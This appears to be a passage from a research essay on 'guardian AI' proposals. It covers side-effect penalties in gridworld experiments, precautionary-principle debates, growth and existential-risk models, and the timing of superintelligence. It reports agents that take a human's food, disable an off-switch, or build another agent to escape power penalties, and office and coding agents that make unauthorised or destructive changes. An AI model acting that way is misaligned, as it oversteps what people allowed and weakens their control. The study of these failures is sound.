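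Maxipok does not count losses that fall short of an existential catastrophe, wherever one draws that line. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this with a case called "Strong World Government", in which advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. Under maxipok, the world government is the right choice, because a 5 per cent loss is not an existential catastrophe.

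The paper measures what this leaves out by splitting the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P*₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. With the action, these become *P*₁ and *K*₁. The change in expected value is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. If the future without a world government has a value of 1, creating that government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1, a gain of 0.01, and a trajectory impact of 1 × −0.05, a loss of 0.05. Humanity is worse off by 0.04, but only the gain counts under maxipok.

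The same thing could happen in the three-policy example. If the licensing system permanently made the mature civilisation 8 per cent less valuable, open development would have the slightly higher expected value, but maxipok would still favour licensing. A guardian that judged each restriction separately could also impose one 5 per cent loss after another, and after fourteen of them the future would have less than half its original value. Judging the restrictions together would prevent this, but the guardian would still have a reason to keep restricting people up to the point where the total loss counted as a catastrophe.

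The paper calls one possible defence of Maxipok "Dichotomy". If nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or almost worthless, and no action can produce anything in between, then reducing the chance of catastrophe is the only thing that matters much. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply in this way rather than varying continuously. He has also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track". In that case, people would eventually repair the damage done by a somewhat authoritarian world government.

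*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Dichotomy, the view that the future's value will be close to one of two extremes. This is partly because different groups may divide up the future's resources and use them well or badly, so the overall value could fall anywhere in between. A guardian that enforced its restrictions permanently poses a further problem for Dichotomy, because people could not correct its mistakes. It could hold humanity at 95 per cent of its potential, or at 60 per cent, for as long as it lasted.

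## Interference in small experiments: agents that stop others from changing things

Researchers have no guardian AI to experiment on, but much simpler agents have learned to block other people's changes without being told to. This happened in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares in which an agent moves one square at a time, when researchers tried to make the agents more careful.

### The side-effect problem

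The agents learn by reinforcement, using trial and error to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Their designer writes the reward function, which normally covers little beyond the task. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly will break a vase in its path if going round it takes longer. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but a full list of things to leave alone would be endless. AI researchers call this the side-effect problem.

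Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general penalty that needs no such list. At each step the agent receives

*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s*′)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *s*′, and *β* sets how much deviations matter. Going round a vase costs only a few steps, so even a modest penalty protects it. An agent making an omelette has no way to spare the eggs, so it breaks them and accepts the penalty, provided the omelette earns enough.

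The formula leaves the designer to choose both the baseline and the measure. The DeepMind researchers compared three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

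Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise version in *Conservative Agency* (2019), where they point out that each baseline assumes something about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that everything was in order at the outset, so even the moving hands of a clock count as a deviation. The inaction baseline assumes that ordinary processes would put things in order if the agent stayed out of the way. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people would.

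The measures of deviation build on the idea of reachability. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[*γ*ᴺ]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, *γ* is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks as the journey gets longer, and is 0 if the agent can never get there.

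The simplest measure is unreachability, *d* = 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), which rises as it gets harder to return to the baseline. But breaking one vase already makes the baseline unreachable, so breaking a hundred carries the same penalty. An agent that has to do one irreversible thing then has no reason under this measure to avoid others.

Relative reachability corrects this by looking at every possible state *x* and averaging the losses over all *n* of them:

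*d* = (1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

A hundred broken vases put many more states out of reach than one does, so the penalty is larger.

Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues proposed, uses a set of *m* goals instead of states:

*d* = (1/*m*) Σ |*V*ᵢ(*s*′) − *V*ᵢ(*s*)|

Here *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* if it pursued goal *i*. The goals can be random. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in their small worlds.

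The attainable utility penalty applies to gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses. This matters for shutdown because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch intact. In one test, an agent penalised only for losses did disable the switch. But penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

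### Sushi and Vase

In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end, a hungry human eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and nothing for anything else. It can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it disturbs the dish.

Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, averaged the results over 20 runs, and scaled performance so that 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 was the behaviour they hoped to avoid. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it left the sushi alone most of the time. Adding a penalty with the starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility. The agent stepped into the square with the dish and took it off the belt, so the human could not eat it.

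Once the human eats the sushi, the agent can never again reach a state in which the dish still exists, and many such states were reachable at the start. Taking the dish away keeps them reachable, so the agent gets a smaller penalty if it stops the human from eating. Its task had nothing to do with food, so its motive to interfere came entirely from the penalty, which was meant to make it careful.

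The unreachability penalty did not cause this behaviour, but only because it is so crude. The agent could not get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and could not affect any decision. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, the human eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. All the penalties performed close to the best possible level with these baselines.

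The inaction baseline fails in a different gridworld, Vase. The belt now carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. The researchers call this offsetting, because the agent undoes its own effect to return to the baseline.

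The stepwise baseline avoids the problem. Once the vase is safely off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so an intact vase is no longer a deviation. With discounted relative reachability, the agents behaved as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the human's food off the belt | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the food alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
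| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the food alone | Rescues the vase |

Some versions avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. If the measure ignores delays and counts only losses, the agent has no penalty to offset after taking the vase off the belt, because it could always put the vase back.

Turner and colleagues found the same two failures with attainable utility. In their interference test, a pallet moves towards a human, and the agent should reach its own goal without disturbing the pallet. The agent with a starting-state baseline took extra steps to stop it. In their version of the vase test, the agent with an inaction baseline put the vase back. A planning agent with the stepwise baseline passed both tests and three others, which involved pushing a crate, bumping into a human and disabling an off-switch.

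The starting-state baseline favours keeping things as they were, so it does well in Vase and badly in Sushi. People want the vase to stay whole and the sushi to be eaten, but the baseline contains no information about that difference.

### When an agent has an incentive to interfere

A later paper by much the same group made the idea of interference precise. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the thought that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They therefore replace the penalty with a bonus for keeping future tasks possible:

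*β* · *D* · Σ *F*(*i*) *V*ᵢ(*s*)

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be to reach state *i*, and *V*ᵢ(*s*) is how reachable that state is from the current one. The factor *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − *γ* before then. An agent that breaks a vase loses some of its bonus because it can no longer do any task that needs the vase.

Interference, in this paper, is a departure from a default course of action, such as doing nothing, for some purpose other than the current task. To test for it, the researchers set the task reward to zero, so that only the bonus remains. Let *W*(*π*) be the total discounted bonus that the agent can expect from policy *π*, and let *π*′ be the default policy. The agent has an interference incentive if there is any policy for which

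*W*(*π*) > *W*(*π*′)

In other words, an agent with no task at all would still gain by stepping in.

The paper's smallest example has two states, *x*₀ and *x*₁. By default, the world moves from *x*₀ to *x*₁ and can never go back, as when somebody eats the only dish of sushi. The agent can also hold the world at *x*₀. The bonus at the first moment is the same either way, so the comparison depends on what follows:

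- If the agent lets the change happen, it gets *γβF*(1).
- If the agent prevents the change, it gets *γβ*(*F*(0) + *γF*(1)).

Dividing both by *γβ* and rearranging shows that preventing the change is better whenever

*F*(0) > (1 − *γ*)*F*(1)

Suppose that both states are equally likely to be the next goal, *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.99. Letting the change happen is then worth 0.495 and preventing it is worth 0.985, about twice as much. Holding the world at *x*₀ keeps both states available. If the next task requires *x*₁, the agent reaches it one step later, which reduces the value of completing the task by 1 per cent. The agent therefore has an incentive to interfere unless the changed state is at least 100 times as likely as the original to be the next goal. If *γ* is 0.999, the ratio rises to 1,000. An agent that cares more about the distant future has a stronger reason to block irreversible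 changes, since the delay matters less to it.

The researchers fix this by ignoring future tasks that would have been impossible anyway. They imagine a second agent that starts from the default world, and give the real agent credit for a task only if both could complete it. If they need *N* and *N*′ steps, the credit is *γ* raised to the larger number. In the example, the default world has already moved to *x*₁, so the second agent can never reach *x*₀, and the real agent gets no credit for keeping *x*₀ available. Letting the change happen is still worth 0.495, but preventing it is now worth only 0.490 because of the delay.

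The researchers tested this in another version of Sushi, where the route that interferes with the dish is longer than the direct one. They trained each agent for 50,000 episodes and counted interferences in the last 1,000. With exact calculations, the agent without the baseline took the longer route and stopped the human from eating once per episode, while the agent with the baseline never interfered, across 10 runs. They also tried a small neural network that learns to estimate the bonus. Over 50 runs, it interfered an average of 0.64 ± 0.07 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 ± 0.01 times with it.

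Adding the baseline did not change the number of side effects in the other gridworlds, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Agents using the approximation still caused some side effects in all of these worlds, from 0.12 per episode in the easiest to 1.04 in the hardest. The hardest world has only three boxes and three coins, but the exact method ran out of memory there, so the approximation's modest results were the best available.

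Krakovna and colleagues also prove that an agent with this filter never has an interference incentive, but the proof covers only deterministic worlds, where each action has one possible result. Chance makes the default ambiguous. Suppose a human walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should let the human do so in those cases, and should avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90 per cent. Averaging over both possibilities does not distinguish them, so the agent would need to know whether the human was going to break the vase this time. The researchers do not see how to give it that knowledge outside a simulation.

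### Later work on side effects

These experiments are six to eight years old, but researchers still use baselines. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a no-action comparison as typical of the side-effects literature, and an agent design in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise version. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) extends the problem to groups of agents that each do their own job correctly but can cause harm together, and uses a supervising process to penalise them for that harm.

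In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) drop the starting-state baseline after a short discussion because "this level of stagnation does not seem desirable in the real world". They also describe a loophole in measures such as attainable utility, which track only what the agent itself can do. An agent penalized for gaining power could build a second agent that it doesn't control and let that one gain the power.

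Recent tests of language-model agents that can send emails and edit files show that side effects remain common in far more capable systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives each of its 201 office tasks a list of changes the user has authorised, rather than a baseline state, and counts any other change as collateral damage. Across 11 models, the agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fitted the description, the list was empty and the models' instructions told them to ask instead of guessing. They made a change anyway 38.8 per cent of the time.

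*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents harmless requests that could be completed in a harmful way. One request was for a script that merges one file into another without merging the same content again on a second run. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file. The newest agents completed 95 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 37 per cent without causing the harm. The researchers had selected tasks that led weaker models to cause harm, so these figures do not show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Both benchmarks concern changes that an agent makes itself, and neither tests whether it would stop someone else from making one.

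*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) comes closer to a guardian's situation because it measures harm to another person instead of changes in the agent's own options. In its small simulated world, people ask for water that may be poisoned, while the agent has a rewarding task of its own. Serving poisoned water counts as harm, and so does failing to help before a deadline. Agents with a protected measure of care caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the people want only clean water and never want to do anything risky, so the experiment could not show whether a caring agent would become overprotective.

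### The baselines applied to a guardian

The gridworld results are only loosely analogous to a guardian AI. The human in Sushi is a simple mechanism that eats whatever arrives. The agents had no understanding of what people want, and their penalties protected only their own options. The researchers could also calculate the default course of events exactly. A guardian would differ in all these respects, so the experiments cannot predict its behaviour. But if its makers wanted to limit its effects on the world, they too would have to decide what to compare those effects with.

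Suppose the designers chose as the baseline the world as it is on the day they switch the guardian on. Every invention, migration or new religion makes some earlier state of the world impossible to recover. With a measure like relative reachability, the guardian would have a reason to prevent all of them, just as the agent had a reason to remove the sushi. The two-state example suggests that a guardian concerned with the distant future would be especially strict. It would accept an irreversible change only if people were overwhelmingly more likely to need the new state than the old one, which is very hard to establish for an untried technology.

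The inaction baseline, the world as it would have been without the guardian, removes the reason for this freeze. But it also gives the guardian no reason to stop disasters that humans cause. If a terrorist group was going to release an engineered virus anyway, the resulting deaths are part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues accept this in their 2020 paper, reasoning that the baseline can include bad outcomes, but these are not the agent's side effects because the agent did not cause them. That is sensible for a robot that carries boxes, but a guardian exists to prevent such outcomes, so its reason to act would have to come from its main goal. An attainable utility penalty would even discourage it from stopping the virus, since the penalty applies to any large change from the baseline.

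The inaction baseline could also fail to restrain a guardian if humanity would have died out without it. Relative reachability would then compare the guardian's world with an empty one, from which no future with people in it can be reached. The guardian could leave people with far fewer possible futures than they have today without incurring a penalty, because all of those futures would have been lost if it had done nothing.

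Under the stepwise baseline, the guardian may have no incentive to lift its restrictions. The 2020 paper illustrates this with an agent that opens a door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for opening the door, but once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to go back and close the door. A guardian might similarly impose an emergency ban that stays in force without further effort. It would be penalized once, for imposing the ban, and the penalty would give it no reason to end the ban after the emergency. Largely because of such delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues now recommended comparing with inaction from the beginning and relying on the task reward to prevent the harmful kind of offsetting. For a guardian, that baseline brings back the problem of the empty world.

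Doing nothing can also be hard to define. In the 2018 paper's example, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Similarly, if a guardian AI were containing a dangerous virus and a moment's inaction could cause a catastrophe, almost any restriction it imposed would seem minor compared with that catastrophe.

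The gridworld remedy cannot simply be applied to a guardian, because a guardian's task is itself to interfere in the ordinary sense of the word. Even a perfect baseline would not settle which of its restrictions are legitimate. The formal definition counts a departure from the default as interference only if it serves a purpose other than the task. Taking a human's lunch is clearly interference when the task is to reach a goal square, because the lunch has nothing to do with that task. A guardian that stops a group from building a weapon, however, is doing its job. If its mandate is to make extinction as unlikely as possible, closing every biology department is also part of its job, so the definition does not count that as interference either.

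The mandate would have to specify which human activities the guardian may block, much as the office benchmark specifies which changes an agent may make. The benchmark's designers could list the permitted changes for each task in advance, but a guardian's makers would have to write a list that covers technologies nobody has invented yet. If they let the guardian add anything comparably dangerous to the list, what it blocked would depend largely on how it judged the danger.

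## When forgoing technology raises risk

Banning a technology can cause deaths as well as prevent them. If a guardian AI stops research because it might produce a new pathogen, the ban may also prevent the development of a vaccine for the next natural pandemic. A guardian that considered the dangers of inventions but not the dangers of doing without them could make extinction more likely.

### The precautionary principle

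Regulators have argued about this problem for decades in terms of the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, which governments endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a strong form that also covers lesser harms and reverses the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to do something new must first show that it is safe.

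In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong form of the principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a regulator who applied the principle evenly would have to forbid every option. Banning nuclear power, for instance, means burning more coal or using less electricity, and nobody can prove that either is harmless. A guardian AI could escape this paralysis by demanding proof of safety for inventions but not for its own bans, but it would then ban almost every invention.

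Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle makes firms investigate the dangers of their products before harm occurs, but leaves room for trade-offs and does not require anyone to eliminate all risk. Many countries license medicines in roughly this way. It works because the agencies accept good evidence that falls short of proof, which a guardian told to minimise extinction risk would not do.

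In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised a different objection, that people learn what is dangerous mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. If they may try only what they already know to be safe, they stop learning, and they are poorer and less adaptable when something unexpected happens. His argument is persuasive for aircraft and medicines but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. It gives a guardian good reason to permit experiments that could at worst cause a local disaster, but not experiments that could kill everyone.

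In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner tries to save the precautionary principle by narrowing it. He keeps the worst-case rule, maximin, but restricts it to realistic threats and to cases that meet three conditions: people have no reliable probabilities, the other options could turn out unacceptably badly, and people care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. A permanent freeze on technology would meet the last condition only if people cared little about what a mature civilisation could achieve. The freeze would also have to guarantee an acceptable minimum, which it doesn't do if humanity can die out during it.

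Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), requires precautions to be proportional to the threat. Part of proportionality is consistency, which means a regulator may not justify a measure by a version of the principle that would also rule that measure out. So a guardian that forbids anything with a plausible chance of leading to extinction has to consider whether freezing technology also has such a chance.

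### Risks of waiting and risks of acting

Whether forgoing technology raises risk depends largely on where the danger comes from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "state risk" for the danger of remaining in a certain condition. This danger accumulates over time, as the risk of nuclear war does for as long as the weapons exist. A "step risk" comes from making a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Ord calls this a "transition risk", a term that has become common. Stopping development avoids transition risks but prolongs any state risks that more advanced technology would have removed.

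In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, against the risk of waiting. Suppose the world runs a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year until it launches AGI. If another year of safety research would cut the launch risk from 5 to 4 per cent, waiting is clearly better. Once another year would cut it by only 0.05 percentage points, waiting adds more risk than it removes. Binder was surprised by how easily launch risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

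If a guardian reduced the yearly background risk to almost nothing, even a tiny improvement in safety would justify delaying a launch by another year. A more effective guardian would therefore have a stronger argument for never letting anyone launch.

### Growth and the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how the speed of technological progress affects humanity's chance of long-term survival. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of a man-made existential catastrophe, *δ*, depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The probability that no such catastrophe ever happens is

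*S* = exp(−∫ *δ*(*A*ₜ) d*t*)

where the integral adds up the risk over all future time. *S* is above zero only if that total is finite, so the yearly risk has to fall towards zero, and quickly enough.

Under stagnation, *A* stays fixed and so does the risk. At 0.1 per cent a year, roughly the present level in their simulation, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years. Going back to a safer level would not help for long if people developed the same technologies again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were set back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

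If technology keeps advancing, humanity passes through each level once, and the total risk becomes

∫ (*δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ*) d*A*

where *Ȧ* is the speed of progress. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent during a dangerous period, taking a hundred years to get through it carries an 18 per cent risk of catastrophe, while taking fifty carries 9.5 per cent. If no safer period ever follows, catastrophe is certain at any speed, though faster progress may bring it sooner.

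This simple model gives no reason to expect a safer period, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add policy. Society keeps a fraction *x* of its potential consumption and gives up the rest for safety, through bans or spending. The yearly risk is then

*δ* = *δ̄* *A*^α *x*^β

with *β* greater than both *α* and 1, *α* above zero, and *δ̄* a constant. Technology by itself makes the world more dangerous, and sacrifice makes it safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up a larger share. The risk rises at first and later falls, in what the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve that some economists draw for pollution. It falls fast enough for permanent survival to be possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly as people get richer (formally, if a parameter *γ* is greater than 1). With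 *γ* at 1.5, a fairly standard value, the simulated risk starts to fall about 25 years from now and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year leap in technology adds only about 0.7 percentage points to that.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". One reader there doubts that this holds if the risk ahead rises high enough. It does hold in the simple model, because any constant risk is eventually fatal, but that can take a very long time. At 0.01 per cent a century, the figure for the freeze in the earlier three-policy example, humanity could expect to last about a million years. Someone might reasonably prefer that to a period with even odds of extinction, unless they placed enormous value on what lay beyond it.

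The result is also weaker when the danger comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. Faster development can then raise or lower the total risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that complete stagnation is the safest path. They add that their paper is not an argument against regulation, because regulation is one of the main ways risk falls in their model. They also assume that society chooses its safety policy well, but cite work arguing that real policy is far from optimal. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

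A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier version of the model, argues that wealth matters less than conflict. Rich countries will still build dangerous weapons if they fear their rivals will conquer them. If countries could solve that problem and understood the risks well, they could have both high consumption and very low existential risk. This supports having a guardian but counts against a freeze, because a guardian strong enough to stop countries from fighting would have removed much of the danger of letting them develop.

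In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the American economist Charles Jones assumes that society can safely stop using AI, and reaches a more cautious result. The AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, so society has to decide when to switch it off. In a simple version of the model, it should run until a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, that means running it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Suppose a year of life is worth six years' consumption now. If people's welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption (*γ* = 1), reaching ten takes 40 years and carries a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (*γ* = 2), it takes four and a half years and the risk is about 4 per cent. Jones also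 finds that people should accept much more risk if the AI would lengthen their lives as well as make them richer.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger ends when development stops. Jones assumes that it does, while in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model it continues forever. A guardian AI's job is to ensure that stopping development does end the danger, as Jones assumes.

### Natural extinction

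Asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases would remain even if a guardian eliminated every man-made danger. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate an upper limit on the risk from such natural causes, based on the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly probability of natural extinction is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a yearly probability of one in 14,000, humans would have had only about one chance in a million of surviving this long, so the true probability is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, they would have had one chance in ten, so the true probability is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers this second bound to one in 870,000.

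Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that survivorship bias usually makes little difference to the result, even though only a species that has lasted long enough to do science can ask the question. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, and would look back on a short history. The correction could be large if science always took about 200,000 years to develop, but they consider that implausible.

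Humanity's long history of survival rules out a high annual extinction risk but can't distinguish between low ones, so the figure of one in 87,000 a year is an upper bound rather than an estimate. At that rate, humanity would have about one chance in 100,000 of surviving another million years, which would seem a powerful argument against a permanent freeze on technology. The argument is weaker if the true rate is lower. The chance of surviving that long is 32 per cent at one in 870,000 a year, and 99 per cent at one in 100 million, the lowest rate considered.

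Natural extinction is a reason not to freeze technology for ever, but the same figures suggest that it is a poor reason to hurry. Even at one in 870,000 a year, the risk of natural extinction during a ten-thousand-year freeze would be only 1.1 per cent. The yearly man-made risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation is 870 times the yearly natural risk.

### A guardian that keeps the technology

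The strongest reply is that a guardian could develop advanced technology for itself, use it to deflect asteroids and contain diseases, and deny it to people. Natural risk would then fall while humanity stagnated.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own equation supports this. Consumption, *C*, is *A* times *x*, so the yearly risk can also be written as

*δ* = *δ̄* *A*^(α−β) *C*^β

Because *β* is greater than *α*, the risk falls as technology advances if consumption does not rise. With the values in the simulation, doubling *A* halves the risk. This result does not depend on people controlling the technology, so a guardian could keep their living standards constant forever and put all the gains into safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a closely related formula would strongly penalise rising consumption in an economy run by AI. The guardian would still face the transition risks of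 its own research, though it could presumably manage them more carefully than competing laboratories would.

So the growth models and the natural-risk figures count against freezing technology everywhere, but much less against freezing it only for humans. Under a guardian that does the latter, most of the remaining losses are unrelated to extinction. By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, most of them from disease and ageing. Ageing kills individuals without endangering the species, so a guardian with a mandate to prevent extinction would have no reason to treat it. It might even have a reason not to, if people could turn the necessary biology into weapons. A mandate like Goertzel's, which includes a duty to abolish disease and involuntary death, would prevent many of these deaths, but the guardian would still decide which medicines people could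 have.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts these deaths at the centre of the argument. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have on average 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *p*, it increases life expectancy whenever

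(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever *p* is below about 97 per cent. The figure depends heavily on the assumed gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make the launch safer. These are some of his optimal delays, without discounting or any improvement in the quality of life:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 95% risk now |
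|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 16.9 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The best delays are short because people die while they wait. Discounting future years at 3 per cent can change this result because it reduces the value of very long lives. If launching carries a 50 per cent risk that falls by 0.1 per cent a year, discounting changes the best policy from launching at once to waiting 142 years. Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly and perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety research would achieve most.

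Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and largely ignores what living people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of being killed in return for a thousand-year life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, but Bostrom does not mention consent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's perspective as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. His 2003 paper showed that if future people count, very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk.

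A guardian could weaken the case for launching superintelligence quickly by curing ageing. Bostrom suggests that if age-related decline were about to fall by 90 per cent, waiting 50 years for a much safer launch might make sense. This argument for delay would not apply if the guardian let people go on dying of old age.

Bostrom also describes how a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. When the launch date arrives, those in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and they may feel the same at every later date. Or the people with influence may always be fairly young and healthy, so that each new group has its own reasons to delay. Bostrom thinks competition would normally end such delays, but he worries more about them if a single dominant actor controls the timing, as a guardian AI would.

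### Thiel's warning about fear

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, is more worried about how people come to accept such an arrangement. In June 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that one-world governance is the default political answer to existential risks, a remark that Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* reports with approval. Thiel uses the biblical Antichrist to represent the ruler who would exploit this by talking constantly about Armageddon. In his lectures, according to Fortune (2026), this ruler is a self-described protector who promises peace, safety and an end to technological risk. A 2026 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe portrays him as a benevolent technocrat.

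*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the EA Forum, reconstructs an argument that people should accept more technological risk than they now do. In this argument, stagnation leads to conflict because people fight over a fixed pool of resources, and AI seems to be the only likely source of growth in the near future.

Some of the answers concern Thiel himself and don't show that his argument is wrong. Fortune observed that his portrait of the Antichrist fits everyone who wants to regulate him, and Douthat suggested in the interview that such a ruler would be glad of the surveillance tools that Palantir makes. A better answer is that fear of catastrophe has not led to world government. Eighty years of fear of nuclear war have produced treaties, inspections and export controls instead. And even if Thiel is right about the political danger, a would-be ruler's warnings about an engineered pandemic would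 not make it any less deadly.

The claim that stagnation leads to conflict is plausible in a world of rival states, but a guardian could keep the peace by force. People might then fight less than they do now, even if they had very little to share.

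## Keeping humanity on Earth: safety against lost expansion

Nothing travels faster than light, so a guardian AI on Earth could not police people who lived around other stars. News from Gliese 581, a star about 20 light-years away, takes about 20 years to arrive. If the guardian then sent a ship at a quarter of the speed of light, it would arrive about a century after the event. In that time the settlers could have built a devastating weapon, or an AI more capable than the guardian. The surest way for the guardian to prevent this would be to keep everyone on Earth.

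The economist Robin Hanson has argued that any strong central government would have a motive to ban interstellar settlement, whether or not it feared a particular weapon. Once a group leaves, the government loses control over how the group's descendants change, and they may eventually return as rivals. A single departure is enough to create this risk, because one colony can found others. Hanson considers such a ban dangerous. A guardian AI could adopt the same policy without wanting power for its own sake, because it needs control to carry out its mandate.

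### Deudney and Torres on conflict between worlds

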